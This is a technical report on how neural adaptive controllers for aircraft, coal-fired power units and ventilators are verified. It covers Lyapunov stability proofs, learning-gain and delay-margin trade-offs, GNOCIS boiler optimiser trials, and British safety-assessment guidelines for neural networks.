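# Verifying neural adaptive controllers in aircraft, power units and ventilators: the case studies and what they established

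## How a neural adaptive controller works and what verifying it means

In a neural adaptive controller, a neural network supplies or corrects a machine's commands and changes in response to data from that machine. Control engineers call the machine the plant, whether it is an aircraft, a boiler and its turbine, or a ventilator and the patient's lungs. They use such controllers when a plant may stop behaving as its designers assumed, for example because a control surface jams, a new delivery of coal burns differently, or one patient's lungs are stiffer than the last patient's. In *Application of Neural Networks in High Assurance Systems*, Schumann, Gupta and Liu (2010) surveyed uses in flight control, power plants, medicine and other fields. They warned that continual change in a network limits what conventional validation can assure.

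### Feedback and the PID controller

Cruise control is an everyday example of feedback. The system measures the car's speed, compares it with the speed the driver chose, and adjusts the throttle according to the difference, which engineers call the error. It needs no information about the road ahead. Murray and Åström (2019), in *Cruise control*, simulated a 1,600-kilogram car travelling at 20 metres per second when it meets a 4-degree hill. The throttle goes from 17% of its range to almost full, the speed error stays under 1 metre per second, and the car regains its speed after 20 seconds.

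The controller in that simulation is a version of the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, the commonest kind in engineering. It computes its command u from the error e:

u = kp · e + ki · ∫e dt + kd · de/dt

The three constants are the gains, and tuning the controller means choosing them. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, explain the terms as responses to the present error, past errors and the error expected shortly. The proportional term alone leaves a lasting error, because on a hill it adds throttle only while there is an error. For one example process, they calculate that the lasting error is 0.5 of the requested change at a gain of 1 and 0.17 at a gain of 5. The higher gain also makes the response oscillate more, and at a gain of 8 the loop is unstable. The integral term removes the lasting error. The accumulated sum, and therefore the command, keeps changing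 while any error remains, so the system can settle only where the error is zero.

The derivative term amplifies measurement noise, and many engineers leave it out. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, China, where 94.4% of the controllers used only the first two terms, 3.7% used all three, and 1.9% used something more advanced.

Because high gain can make a loop oscillate, engineers calculate a stability margin, which is how much the loop's gain or phase (roughly, the delay in its response) can change before the loop becomes unstable. The integral term can cause a different problem because it accumulates past error. On a 6-degree hill, the simulated throttle reaches its limit but the integral keeps growing, and the car later overshoots its set speed while the excess integral decreases. Learning rules for neural networks also accumulate error,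 so they can have the same problem.

### Adding a network to the baseline controller

A PID controller's gains stay fixed once an engineer has set them. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues point out in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that if the plant drifts far enough, the only remedy is to stop and retune. Aircraft designers have long reduced this problem with gain scheduling. They work out many sets of gains in advance, and the flight computer selects a set based on conditions such as airspeed and altitude. This works for conditions that designers can list beforehand, but they can't list every way a wing might break.

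A controller that corrects itself in operation needs a standard of good behaviour to learn from. This is often a reference model, which calculates how the plant should respond to each command. When the pilot pulls the stick, the model computes how a healthy aircraft would pitch, and the controller learns from the difference between that and the actual motion.

The arrangement that matters most here keeps the conventional controller, called the baseline controller, and adds to its output:

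command = baseline command + network correction

Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), call this adaptive augmentation. The network consists of simple units. Each multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (the weights), adds them up and passes the sum through a curve. Learning means changing the weights, and Jacklin and colleagues give a form that nearly all the learning rules share:

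new weight = old weight + learning gain × learning error

If the learning succeeds, the correction cancels whatever the designers got wrong, and the baseline controller can work as usual. The learning gain is hard to choose because a damaged aircraft may need useful learning within a few seconds, which favors a high gain, but a high gain can make the learning unstable.

A network can also estimate unknown properties of the plant, and a separate calculation then turns the estimates into commands. Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026) call this indirect control in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*. In direct control, the network shapes the command itself. The mathematics of the two is similar, but the difference matters for safety checks because an estimated physical quantity has a plausible range, and software can reject a value outside it. Wilkinson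 and colleagues warn that setting such bounds may be infeasible for a direct controller.

Neither kind can overcome the physical limits of the hardware. For example, if an actuator fails and the remaining ones cannot move the aircraft in the required direction, learning cannot restore that movement.

### Fixed networks, retrained networks and online learning

The word "adaptive" covers systems whose weights change at very different times, and sometimes systems whose weights never change in use.

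Engineers train a fixed network beforehand and then freeze it. Wilkinson and colleagues describe an aircraft fuel gauge by Goodrich and Barron Associates in which a network replaced a large lookup table relating sensor signals to fuel level. The developers trained the network on data from a detailed model of the fuel system and checked it against separate data. They also showed mathematically that its output could not change abruptly between the test points. They then switched off learning, so these results still held for the network that would fly.

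A retrained network learns from new plant data at intervals and stays fixed in between. Each version can therefore undergo the same checks as a fuel gauge, if the schedule leaves time and someone has decided which tests a new version must pass. Most of this advantage is lost if new versions are installed automatically without being checked.

With online learning, the weights change continuously while the network controls the plant. The weights in use at any moment depend on everything that has happened since learning began, and probably nobody has tested that particular set. In *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet call the resulting changes difficult or impossible to analyse with standard techniques.

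The literature does not reliably distinguish controllers that learn during operation from those fixed in advance. Gain scheduling is sometimes described as a partial form of adaptive control, though its gains all come from a table that engineers prepared and tested. The first flights in NASA's F-15 programme, in 1999, used a network configured in advance, according to Emami and colleagues, and online learning came later. To interpret a claim that a neural adaptive controller "flew" or "ran a boiler", readers therefore need to know whether its weights were changing at the time.

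### Verification, validation and parameters that move

Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements, while validation checks that the requirements and the finished system suit the real use. For example, a ventilator controller passes verification if it keeps airway pressure within the required band in every test. If that band is harmful to a patient with stiff lungs, the controller fails validation, and further testing against the same requirements will not reveal the problem. Usage varies, and Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, uses "validation" for testing the final code against its requirements, which this report calls verification.

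Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls* sets out the standard safety argument for a conventional flight controller. Engineers use stability margins to show that the control law tolerates errors in their model of the aircraft. They show that the software implements that law exactly, and they confirm the whole argument with flight tests. This approach assumes that people can completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates, an assumption that Rockwell Collins and SIFT, two American contractors who studied adaptive software for civil aviation, identify in the certification process.

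Online learning undermines the assumption for both stability margins and testing. Stability margins describe a loop with fixed gains, and Jacklin argues that they lose their meaning when the gains keep changing. A test is evidence about a program with particular parameters, so if the parameters later change, the result applies to a controller no longer in use. Wilkinson and colleagues add that the weights are real numbers, so even a narrow permitted range contains infinitely many settings. The tester also cannot easily say what the right output would be, because it depends on a learning history that the tester does not know.

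Learning software still does the same thing every time if it is given the same starting weights and the same inputs, as Jacklin and colleagues accept. The learning rule stays constant while the weights change, so engineers can test the rule over many simulated histories. But they cannot reproduce the starting point in service, because a pilot may switch the learning on in mid-flight or the computer may restart. From a different start, the same rule can settle on a different and worse set of weights. Sensor noise also varies from one flight to the next. Tests of a learning controller therefore sample its possible histories, and how much they prove depends on how well the sample covers what will actually happen.

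A neural adaptive controller's weights can drift even when it is controlling well. When the error is close to zero, most of the error signal is sensor noise. The learning rule then fits the weights to that noise, which can move them away from values that were working. Designers can pause learning when the error is small, or inject a small deliberate disturbance so that there is always a real response to learn from. Jacklin and colleagues consider both remedies ad hoc and very difficult to verify by analysis.

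### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical proof is the only evidence that can cover infinitely many cases. For learning controllers, it usually relies on Lyapunov's method, which involves showing that an energy-like quantity does not grow. The usual result is boundedness, which means that errors and weights stay within some limit. Convergence, in which the weights settle to steady values, is a separate, stronger property. Boundedness can offer limited reassurance because the limit may be wide. Jacklin and colleagues note that the theory gives neither the size of the final error bound nor the time needed to reach it, and a pilot near the ground needs to know both.

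Engineers use simulation to get the numbers that proofs leave out. They generally begin with a simple linear model on a desktop computer and move to detailed nonlinear models once the basic design works, because linear models cannot describe some failures, such as a stuck rudder that pushes the aircraft constantly to one side. Covering every combination of conditions is difficult, since three uncertain quantities with five trial values each need 125 runs, and ten need almost ten million. Search programs can steer the runs towards the conditions where stability is deteriorating fastest, which finds more faults per run but does not show that none remain.

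In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real control computer runs against a simulated plant. This catches timing and wiring problems, and it can also reveal arithmetic problems, because computers differ in their numerical routines and in how they handle exceptions. However, the plant is still a model and may contain mistakes.

A runtime monitor is a separate check that limits the network or switches it off during operation, for instance when a weight leaves its permitted range or a statistical measure of confidence in the network falls too low. Monitors are simpler than the network and do not learn, so conventional methods can verify them. But switching off the network can itself be unsafe. A sudden return to the baseline controller can jolt the plant, so designers often fade one command out as the other comes in. And if the aircraft is so badly damaged that only the adapted controller can fly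 it, switching that controller off does not protect the aircraft.

Trials on the real plant avoid the omissions of a model, but they cover few conditions and rarely the worst ones. Test teams will not break a wing in flight, but the software can imitate a failure by freezing a healthy control surface. Between simulation and trials on patients, ventilator researchers can use a test lung, a mechanical device with set resistance and compliance (stretchiness) that stands in for a patient. *Towards Validation of an Adaptive Flight Control Simulation Using Statistical Emulation* treats empirical testing as sufficient for simple systems that behave almost linearly and leave abnormal situations to a person. A network meant to help fly a damaged aircraft is not a simple, almost linear system, and it has to act in abnormal situations.

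### The hazards of the three plants

How much evidence is enough depends on what a bad command can do before someone stops it.

| Plant | How fast harm can occur | Worst failure | Who can intervene | What the system falls back to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Seconds or less | Loss of control, for example after a hardover: a command that runs rapidly to an extreme and stays there | The pilot, if height and time allow | The baseline controller, which may not cope with a damaged aircraft |
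| Power unit (one boiler, turbine and generator) | Often minutes for air and fuel settings; seconds if the flame fails | Furnace explosion | Control-room operators | Conventional control loops, then automatic shutdown |
| Ventilator and lungs | One breath for excess pressure; minutes for lack of oxygen | Fatal lung injury or loss of breathing support | A nurse or doctor, not always at the bedside | Conventional pressure control and relief valves, then ventilation by hand |

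The plants differ more in the last column than in their speeds. Operators can shut down a power unit, though they lose money and electricity, but an aircraft in flight and a patient who cannot breathe both need some controller to keep working.

As a precaution, a controller for a slower plant can also start in advisory mode, where an operator decides whether to apply the settings it proposes, before moving to closed loop, where it applies them automatically. *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* reported that networks in safety-critical systems had been limited to advisory roles for lack of a convincing safety argument. An operator may have minutes to consider a damper setting, but cannot approve corrections to an aircraft's elevator many times a second or changes in pressure within a single breath, so in those cases the network has to act without approval.

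## The stability proofs of the 1990s and what they assume

No one can approve a learning flight controller's corrections one by one, so its designers want assurance before take-off that the learning cannot run out of control. In the 1990s a group at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed a learning controller with a proof of boundedness. *Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control using Neural Networks*, by Calise and Rysdyk, sets out the design and the proof for a tiltrotor, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and tilts its rotors forward to cruise. NASA based the learning controller of its F-15 on this method, according to Nguyen's *Robust Optimal Adaptive Control Method with Large Adaptive Gain*. A ventilator controller of 2009 to 2011 also came with a stability proof.

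### Dynamic inversion and the network's correction

An aircraft model usually predicts the pitch acceleration that an elevator deflection will produce. Dynamic inversion uses the model in reverse. The controller computes a desired acceleration, then solves the model for the deflection that should produce it. With a perfect model, the aircraft would achieve exactly the desired acceleration, and one simple controller could serve every flight condition without a gain schedule.

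Models are never perfect. Suppose the model assumes that each degree of elevator produces a pitch acceleration of 2 degrees per second squared, but with a damaged tail it produces only 1.5. To get 6 degrees per second squared, the controller moves the elevator 3 degrees, which gives only 4.5. The missing 1.5 is the inversion error. The network learns to predict this error, and the controller adjusts its request to compensate, but a larger request also increases the error. A request for 7.5 gives only about 5.6, so the network has to keep increasing its correction until the request reaches 8, which produces the intended 6.

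The XV-15 tiltrotor was a hard test for Calise and Rysdyk's controller because the aircraft's controls change roles as the rotors tilt. In helicopter mode, thrust controls height and pitch controls speed, and in aeroplane mode these roles are reversed. The controller used a linear model from a single operating point, helicopter flight at 30 knots, and a neural network to compensate for what the model didn't capture. In simulation, Calise and Rysdyk flew the aircraft for 30 seconds on its existing gain-scheduled controller and then switched to the new one, which followed the pitch commands visibly better. Performance was the same elsewhere in the flight envelope, including at 35,000 feet in aeroplane mode.

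### Deriving a bound for one state

The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a single number calculated from the state of the system that is zero at the desired condition and positive everywhere else, like the height of a marble above the bottom of a bowl. If the number falls along every possible motion, the system must be heading for the desired condition, and this can be known without solving the equations of motion. In a learning controller the weights change too, so the number has to include the error in the weights as well as the error in following the command.

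The argument works the same way for a plant with one variable x, which could be a pitch rate:

x' = u + W*b + r

The prime means rate of change, and u is the command. The designers left two things out of their model. One is W*b, a known signal b multiplied by an unknown constant W*. The other is r, a remainder that no choice of weight can reproduce, and the proof assumes that its size never exceeds R. The tracking error is e = x − xref, where xref comes from the reference model. The controller is

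u = xref' − ke − Wb

where k is the fixed gain of the baseline controller and Wb is the correction from a network with one weight. Substituting the command into the plant gives e' = −ke − (W − W*)b + r. The learning law is

W' = G(eb − L|e|W)

G is the learning gain. The term with L, called e-modification or error modification, pulls the weight back towards zero whenever there is an error, which counteracts drift. Now take the Lyapunov function

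V = e²/2 + (W − W*)²/2G

and calculate its rate of change. The term e(W − W*)b appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, which is the reason for giving the learning law this form. What remains is

V' = −ke² + er − L|e|(W − W*)W

The product (W − W*)W equals (W − W*/2)² − W*²/4, so it can never be lower than −W*²/4. Therefore

V' ≤ −|e| (k|e| − R − LW*²/4)

and V falls whenever |e| exceeds (R + LW*²/4)/k. The designers don't need to know W* for this, only a cap on its size. With k = 2, R = 0.1, L = 0.4 and W* = 1, the threshold is 0.1.

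### Why the error can exceed the threshold

The proof does not show that 0.1 is the largest error that can occur. V includes both tracking error and weight error, so the tracking error can grow while V falls if the weight error shrinks fast enough. A controller that starts with e = 0 and W = 0, for example, has a weight error of 1, which accounts for all of V. Some of V then turns into tracking error before the network has learned its correction.

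To find a real limit, look for the places where V can rise at all. The expression for V' can be positive only if |e| is below 0.1 and W lies between −0.207 and 1.207, which makes the weight error at most 1.207. The largest V in that region is 0.1²/2 + 1.207²/2G. V cannot climb past this value, and the controller starts below it. Since e²/2 is never more than V,

|e| ≤ √(0.1² + 1.207²/G)

which is about 0.39 for G = 10 and 0.16 for G = 100. The threshold is the same in both cases, but a higher learning gain converts less of the initial weight error into tracking error. The limits are somewhat pessimistic. If b = 1, and r and L are set to zero, the equations can be solved exactly, and the error peaks at 0.21 for G = 10 and 0.09 for G = 100.

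The L term doubles the threshold from 0.05 to 0.1, but without it the argument would give no limit on the weight, because V could rise at any value of W as long as the error was small.

A higher gain tightens the limit on tracking error but loosens the limit on weight error, which the same calculation puts at 1.25 for G = 10 and 1.57 for G = 100. Similarly, in the tiltrotor theorem, Calise and Rysdyk note that larger commands leave less room for the weights to deviate and so call for a lower learning gain.

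### What has to be true of the aircraft

Everything above depends on R. As Shin (2005) explains in *Neural Network Based Adaptive Control for Nonlinear Dynamic Regimes*, a network can match an unknown function closely only over a limited region of states, so the designers need a value of R for every state that the aircraft might visit. The limit on r keeps the aircraft inside the region but holds only while the aircraft is there, so the theorem avoids circularity by requiring a region large enough to contain all the excursions it allows. Engineers can check this requirement against wind-tunnel data for an intact aircraft, but they have no such data for one that has just lost part of a wing, which is the case they wanted the network for. Emami and colleagues add that the basic method assumes that sensors measure every state and that the error depends only on those states, which is untrue when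 there are gusts.

The one-state plant also responds to u exactly as strongly as the designers expected, but a real elevator may not. *Robust Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control for Consistent Handling Qualities* (Rysdyk and Calise, 2005) assumes that each change in the network's output changes the inversion error by a smaller amount. Under this assumption, the successive corrections in the elevator example (1.5, 0.375 and so on) shrink and converge on a solution. For a single control, the real effect must have the same sign as the modelled effect and be less than twice as strong. This condition still holds if damage only weakens the elevator, but not if it reverses the elevator's effect.

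Actuators cause more trouble, because the proof treats the command as acting at once, whereas a real control surface takes time to move. Calise and Rysdyk tested this on a simple pitch model. With their standard learning law, an actuator lag of 0.03 seconds that the design had ignored made the model unstable. A modified law with extra damping remained stable at 0.1 seconds, though at the time they had a proof of it only for networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Their 2005 design also keeps the error correction slower than the actuators, so the lag matters less.

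An actuator can also reach its limit. The network then keeps accumulating an error it cannot remove, as the cruise control's integral term did on the steeper hill. The Georgia Tech group's remedy, pseudo-control hedging, estimates how much of the requested acceleration the actuator failed to deliver and holds the reference model back by that amount, so the shortfall produces no error for the network to correct. Shin used hedging in simulations of an F-15 at high angles of attack.

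Structural vibration is harder to fit into the proof. A bending wing or fuselage has its own motion, which commands can excite and sensors can pick up. Its contribution to r depends on what the controller has recently done, so no one can set R in advance. Nguyen, Ishihara and colleagues, in *Bounded Linear Stability Analysis*, list vibration among the effects that designers leave out, along with the pilot's reactions and the unsteady airflow near a stall. They state that when such effects are present, the basic learning law, without an L term or similar damping, cannot guarantee a bounded error.

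### The learning gain and the delay margin

The proof assumes that the control loop has no delays, but sensors, filters and computers introduce them in real loops. A designer relying on the proof alone would choose a very high G. The delay margin is the extra delay a loop can tolerate before its oscillations begin to grow.

Nguyen and colleagues observe that the weight is a running sum of past errors and so behaves much like the integral term of a conventional controller. In the one-state example with b = 1 and L ignored, the network and baseline controller together are exactly a proportional-integral controller with gains k and G, so standard methods give its delay margin.

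| Learning gain G | Guaranteed limit on tracking error | Guaranteed limit on weight error | Delay margin | Actuator lag at which the loop becomes unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no learning) | 0.55 | 1 | 0.79 s | None |
| 10 | 0.39 | 1.25 | 0.17 s | 0.2 s |
| 100 | 0.16 | 1.57 | 0.02 s | 0.02 s |

At G = 100, a delay of one cycle in a computer that runs 50 times a second uses up the margin. The higher gain makes the error oscillate about three times as fast, but the oscillations die away no sooner. A given delay therefore takes up a larger part of each oscillation, and the correction arrives when the error is already reversing.

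The signal b also affects the margin, because the loop responds to G multiplied by b². Nguyen and colleagues reach the same conclusion for their own example, where stability depends on the learning gain times the mean square of the state. If b doubles during a violent manoeuvre or an upset, the effective learning gain quadruples, so a gain that was safe in gentle flight may no longer be safe.

Nguyen and Boskovic, in *Bounded Linear Stability Margin Analysis of Nonlinear Hybrid Adaptive Control*, found the same trade-off in a simulated twin-engine aircraft missing 25% of its left wing. They approximated the learning loop by a linear one over a short period and calculated its phase margin, the extra phase lag that it could tolerate. The margin fell from 64.1 degrees at a learning gain of 10 to 53.3 at 100, 24.6 at 1,000 and 8.12 at 10,000. A US military specification typically requires 45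 degrees, which limited the gain to 212. At that gain, the network produced large initial errors when used without a second learning method. Their boundedness proof applies to any positive gain, including those that leave less margin than the specification requires.

Engineers could in principle include the delay in the Lyapunov argument. Nguyen and colleagues report that one such attempt gave margins that differed from simulation by at least three orders of magnitude, even for a plant with one state. Their own approximation was closer. Simulated margins were 20 to 30% above its estimates as they varied the plant's unknown parameter, but the approximation describes only a short stretch of recent flight. The most direct method is still to add delay in a simulation until the aircraft is on the verge of instability.

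*L1* adaptive control limits the trade-off by passing the learned command through a low-pass filter, which removes the fast oscillations before they reach the actuators. *Are Phase and Time-Delay Margins Always Adversely Affected by High-Gain?* shows that, for a linear system under a constant disturbance, the delay margin of such a controller stays above a positive minimum however fast it learns. But Nguyen notes that the aircraft no longer follows the original reference model under this design.

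### Convergence, persistent excitation and handling

A weight can stay bounded yet be wrong or never settle. Suppose a network has two weights and its two input signals are always equal. Only the sum of the weights affects the output, so the pairs 1 and 0, 0 and 1, and 5 and −4 all give the same correction, and tracking may be excellent with any of them. If a new manoeuvre makes the signals differ, the three pairs give different corrections, and some could be badly wrong. Jacklin points out that this problem arises easily in practice, because designers feed networks with squares and products of the same measurements, and two accelerometers on one wing may record nearly the same motion.

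Persistent excitation rules this out. It requires the input signals to keep varying in enough independent ways that every combination of weights affects the output. For a single signal b, the mean square over any time window of a fixed length must stay above some positive number. With several signals, the same must hold for every weighted combination of them. If the condition holds and there is no remainder r, the basic learning law brings the weights to their true values, but with a remainder they can only be expected to come near.

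Even with persistent excitation, the weights may take a long time to reach their correct values. In the one-state example of Nguyen and colleagues, the command was a continuous sine wave, the learning gain was 1 and there was no remainder, yet the weight took about 40 seconds to reach its correct value. A pilot in steady flight supplies far less excitation than a sine wave. The controller could shake the aircraft on purpose, but Jacklin notes that this makes control less steady. According to Shin, the L term is attractive because the boundedness proof then no longer needs persistent excitation. Without that condition, however, the proof establishes only boundedness, and evidence on whether the weights settle in practice came only with the F-15 flights that began in 2006.

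Pilots also care how an aircraft moves within its limits. In the one-state example with G = 100, the error never exceeds 0.16, but even with no delay it oscillates about 1.6 times a second and takes about three seconds to fade. A pilot who tries to correct that oscillation adds another delayed feedback loop, which the proof also leaves out.

Calise and Rysdyk designed their reference model to meet ADS-33, the American standard for the handling of military helicopters, so that a pitch command would settle within 1.5 seconds with little overshoot. They wrote that the Lyapunov analysis guarantees ADS-33 performance, but this claims more than their theorem proves. An aircraft handles like its reference model only if it follows the model closely. The theorem shows that the tracking error stays bounded, and that it eventually disappears if the network can match the inversion error perfectly, but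 it doesn't show how long this takes. Jacklin makes the same objection to Lyapunov proofs in general and expects high-fidelity simulation to be a key part of certification.

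## Neural optimisers on coal-fired power units, 1995 to 2005

Power companies began fitting neural networks to coal-fired boilers in the 1990s. These networks acted far more slowly than the flight controllers, and their developers relied on trials rather than stability proofs. One such system, the Generic NOx Control Intelligent System (GNOCIS), chose combustion settings to reduce nitrogen oxides (NOx), pollutants that contribute to smog and acid rain. GNOCIS supplied target values to the boiler's existing controllers. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for American utilities, funded the work with the generating companies PowerGen and Southern Company, the engineering firm Radian International, and the British and American governments.

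### How GNOCIS chose its settings

Giving a coal flame less air reduces NOx but leaves more carbon unburned in the ash, which wastes fuel. Extra air burns more of the carbon but carries more heat up the chimney. Burners designed to produce less NOx make it harder to balance these losses against NOx. Southern Company Services' *500 MW Demonstration of Advanced Wall-Fired Combustion Techniques* (1992) reports that such burners at Hammond Unit 4 in Georgia cut NOx emissions from 1.24 to 0.65 pounds per million Btu of heat in the fuel, while unburned carbon in the ash rose from 5.2% to about 8%.

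GNOCIS took its data from the unit's digital control system, the computers that already ran the boiler. *GNOCIS a Tool for Continuous Combustion Optimization of Utility Boilers* (Menzies, Sorge and Stallings, 1996) describes the setup at Gaston Unit 4 in Alabama, where the control system archived more than 1,000 signals and the developers picked out about 100 that might matter for combustion. They trained the network on the latest three to four months of data, after removing invalid readings and some of the periods when the boiler was moving from one state to another. While running, GNOCIS also checked its sensors, because a faulty oxygen reading would lead to advice for the wrong boiler conditions.

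A network may learn little from months of ordinary operation. If operators always raise the air flow when they raise the load, the network cannot separate the effects of the two. Persistent excitation removes the same difficulty in the stability proofs. The Gaston team therefore ran the unit at unusual settings from time to time, which widened the range over which the network could make estimates.

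The network's inputs included the coal feed to each mill (the machines that grind the coal), the excess oxygen, the tilt of the burners where they could tilt, and the electrical load. From these it predicted NOx, unburned carbon and, in some versions, boiler efficiency. As Turner and Mayes (2005), in *Advanced Optimisation*, explain, power stations usually ran the model in reverse, to find the settings that would give the emissions they wanted. Write u for the settings that GNOCIS may change and d for conditions that it has to accept, such as the load. A typical problem is then

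choose u to minimise N(u, d), subject to C(u, d) ≤ Cmax and umin ≤ u ≤ umax

where N and C are the network's predictions of NOx and unburned carbon. The station could also minimise carbon under a NOx limit, or maximise efficiency. The predictions form a surface over all the possible settings, and the optimiser moves downhill on it, in the description given by the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, until it reaches a minimum.

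In advisory mode at Gaston, GNOCIS showed its recommended settings on the operators' usual screens. Operators could exclude a setting from the optimisation. The display gave one recommendation for the mills then in use and another for the best combination of mills. Gaston later ran GNOCIS in closed loop as well.

A boiler's best settings change as ash builds up, equipment wears and the coal varies. The version at Hammond dealt with this through error correction, which in its simplest form adds the latest gap between measured and predicted NOx to every new prediction. This helps the optimiser respect a NOx limit, but it shifts all predictions equally, so the setting with the lowest predicted NOx stays the same even if the boiler's best setting has changed. Retraining can change that setting because it alters the network's weights. Turner and Mayes report that on-line retraining replaced error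 correction in the latest version, GNOCIS Plus. EPRI's *GNOCIS an update of the generic NOx control intelligent system* had already called the original network adaptive, but at Gaston the developers built new models from time to time, so the network was retrained periodically rather than learning online.

### What the trials measured

The project's goal, according to EPRI's update, was to cut NOx by 10 to 35% without worsening other measures of performance. The results came from three units with different boilers and different aims.

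Gaston 4 was a 270-megawatt unit with nine burners on each of two facing walls. Its closed-loop test was meant to improve efficiency, not to reduce NOx. Menzies and his co-authors compared operation with and without GNOCIS at loads between 250 and 270 megawatts, while the unit followed normal grid demand. They left excess oxygen out of the optimisation. Unburned carbon in the ash fell by about 2.5 percentage points, and boiler efficiency rose by nearly 0.4 points, from about 88.1% to 88.5%. These figures are consistent, since with a coal that is one-tenth ash, the drop in carbon would by itself recover roughly 0.3 points of efficiency. But testing was unfinished when they published, and such a comparison can mislead if the coal or the state of the boiler differed between the two sets of data.

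Kingsnorth 1, near London, was a 500-megawatt unit with burners in the corners of a divided furnace. PowerGen wanted to reduce unburned carbon there while keeping NOx below its existing level of 390 parts per million. The control system let operators adjust only seven things: the burner tilts (which moved together), the excess air and five mill settings. The trial tested whether the model predicted well and gave sensible advice, so it provides less evidence than Gaston of how much the boiler's performance improved.

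The NOx figure comes from Hammond 4, a 500-megawatt unit where Southern Company Services spent six years testing one technology after another. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Demonstration of advanced combustion NOx control techniques for a wall-fired boiler* (2001) reports that extra air ports above the burners cut NOx by 24%, new burners by 48%, and the two together by 68%. GNOCIS was able to cut NOx by a further 10 to 15% while also reducing the fuel needed per unit of electricity. If that percentage refers to the NOx remaining after the burners and air ports, GNOCIS removed another 3 to 5% of the original emissions.

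A 10% gain is hard to detect in a short test. Over 52 days at Hammond, before the new equipment was installed, daily average NOx had a standard deviation of more than 9% of its mean. With that much variation, two three-day averages would differ by 10% or more about one time in five even if nothing had changed, assuming each day's emissions do not depend on the last. The Department describes the project's statistical analysis as rigorous, but it calls the GNOCIS result a "capability", which is a weaker claim than an average over months of routine use.

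The result also depends on how well the boiler was tuned beforehand. EPRI's *Power Plant Optimization Industry Experience* (2005), a review of optimisers from several suppliers, found NOx reductions of 5 to 35%, with most well-tuned boilers between 5 and 20%. Reductions above 25% often came from badly tuned units, where an engineer could have achieved much of the reduction without an optimiser. The 45% reduction that *Modern Power Systems* mentions for GNOCIS Plus at the Mawan power station is a potential maximum at full load.

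### What served as verification

The Kingsnorth team left up to four periods of operation out of the training data and then tested the model on them. A model can pass this standard test of prediction and still lead to bad advice. The optimiser searches for the setting with the lowest predicted NOx, and a prediction can be low because the setting is good or because the model is wrong.

Suppose a boiler emits 300 milligrams of NOx per cubic metre at setting A and 310 at setting B. The model predicts 305 for A and 290 for B. Both predictions are within 7% of the true values, which might look acceptable in a test on past data. But the optimiser selects B because its predicted emissions are 15 milligrams lower, and the boiler emits 10 milligrams more than it would have at A.

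This problem gets worse as the optimiser has more settings to choose from. If 100 settings all truly give 300, and the model's errors are independent, average out to zero and have a standard deviation of 10, the lowest of the 100 predictions will be about 275 on average. The optimiser will then predict a cut of 8% where no cut is possible. With 1,000 settings, the lowest prediction will be about 268. In practice, a network's output varies smoothly, so errors at neighbouring settings are correlated, which weakens the effect but does not remove it. The limit on unburned carbon is affected in the same way, because the optimiser tends to choose settings where the model underestimates the carbon.

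The remedy is to try the recommended setting and measure the result. At Gaston the developers generally added the results of GNOCIS tests to the training data for later models, so after a trial of setting B the next model should no longer predict 290. The boiler has to run at the worse setting during the trial. That is tolerable for NOx, which instruments in the chimney measure continuously, but the method cannot correct errors in predicting quantities that nobody measures.

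The team also checked the model's advice against expert judgement. At Kingsnorth, the station's efficiency engineer and a PowerGen combustion expert worked out what advice an operator should have received in chosen periods, and the team compared this with the model's advice. Menzies and his co-authors concluded that GNOCIS gave advice consistent with good engineering judgement. Such agreement gives some protection against absurd settings. But an optimiser is worth its cost because it finds settings that an expert would have missed, and in those cases the expert's agreement is a poor guide to whether the advice is good.

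Advisory use also affected the design. Gaston's developers did not at first plan to run the system in closed loop, so they saw less need for strict checks on its recommendations. Because the operator had been one of the safeguards, they had to upgrade the system before running it in closed loop.

In closed loop, the limits on each setting do much to constrain the optimiser. In a small numerical example by Turner and Mayes, with one fixed input and two adjustable ones, the optimiser moved the adjustable inputs from 340 and 245 to their lower limits of 100 and 50. They note that the best settings often lie on a limit. When that happens, whoever entered the limit has in effect chosen the setting, so a reviewer should examine the limit at least as closely as the network. Limits on single settings can also allow unsafe combinations. For example, a low air flow and a high coal feed may each be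 acceptable alone but unsafe together.

The baseline controllers beneath the network continued to regulate fuel, air and steam, and automatic trips could shut off the fuel if, for instance, the flame failed. Engineers can verify these systems by conventional methods, whatever the network above them. This was probably the strongest part of the safety case for GNOCIS, at least for dangers that develop quickly and that the trips can detect.

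### The British safety assessments

British engineers were meanwhile asking how to certify a neural network. *Practical assessment of neural network applications* (Nabney, Paven and colleagues, 1997) describes guidelines that Aston University wrote with Lloyd's Register, a company that assesses the safety of ships and industrial equipment. Under the guidelines, the training data counts as part of the program and should be kept under the same control as the project's other documents. Assessors should check both how the developers worked and how the finished network performs.

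Nabney and colleagues tried the guidelines on a sleep monitor already in clinical use and on a prototype for managing car engines. The sleep monitor's developers had tested it on 7,200 samples but had set its performance targets only at the end of the project. The monitor had no check for unfamiliar data and tended to classify unfamiliar brain signals as wakefulness. The engine developers had assumed a particular pattern of measurement noise without testing for it. Despite these faults, the team concluded that assessors should be able to verify and validate a carefully developed network about as effectively as conventional software. The team left networks inside a closed control loop for later work, because these need a different kind of training and raise questions of stability.

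In 2001 Lisboa reviewed industrial uses of neural networks for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Kurd and Kelly of the University of York cite that review in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, where they found that networks were confined to advisory roles because they lacked a convincing safety argument. Kurd and Kelly were less willing than the Aston team to rely on testing. They argue that a safety case for a highly critical system needs analysis of what the network computes as well as good test results, and that the usual network is too opaque for such analysis.

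Yet by 2005, according to EPRI, between 100 and 130 American coal-fired units were using optimisers, all in closed loop. Most suppliers built their products around neural networks. The most likely explanation is that utilities did not regard a boiler optimiser as safety-critical, since the controls and trips beneath it would deal with a dangerous setting. The network's role did not seem to call for the argument that Kurd and Kelly found missing, so nobody had to produce it.

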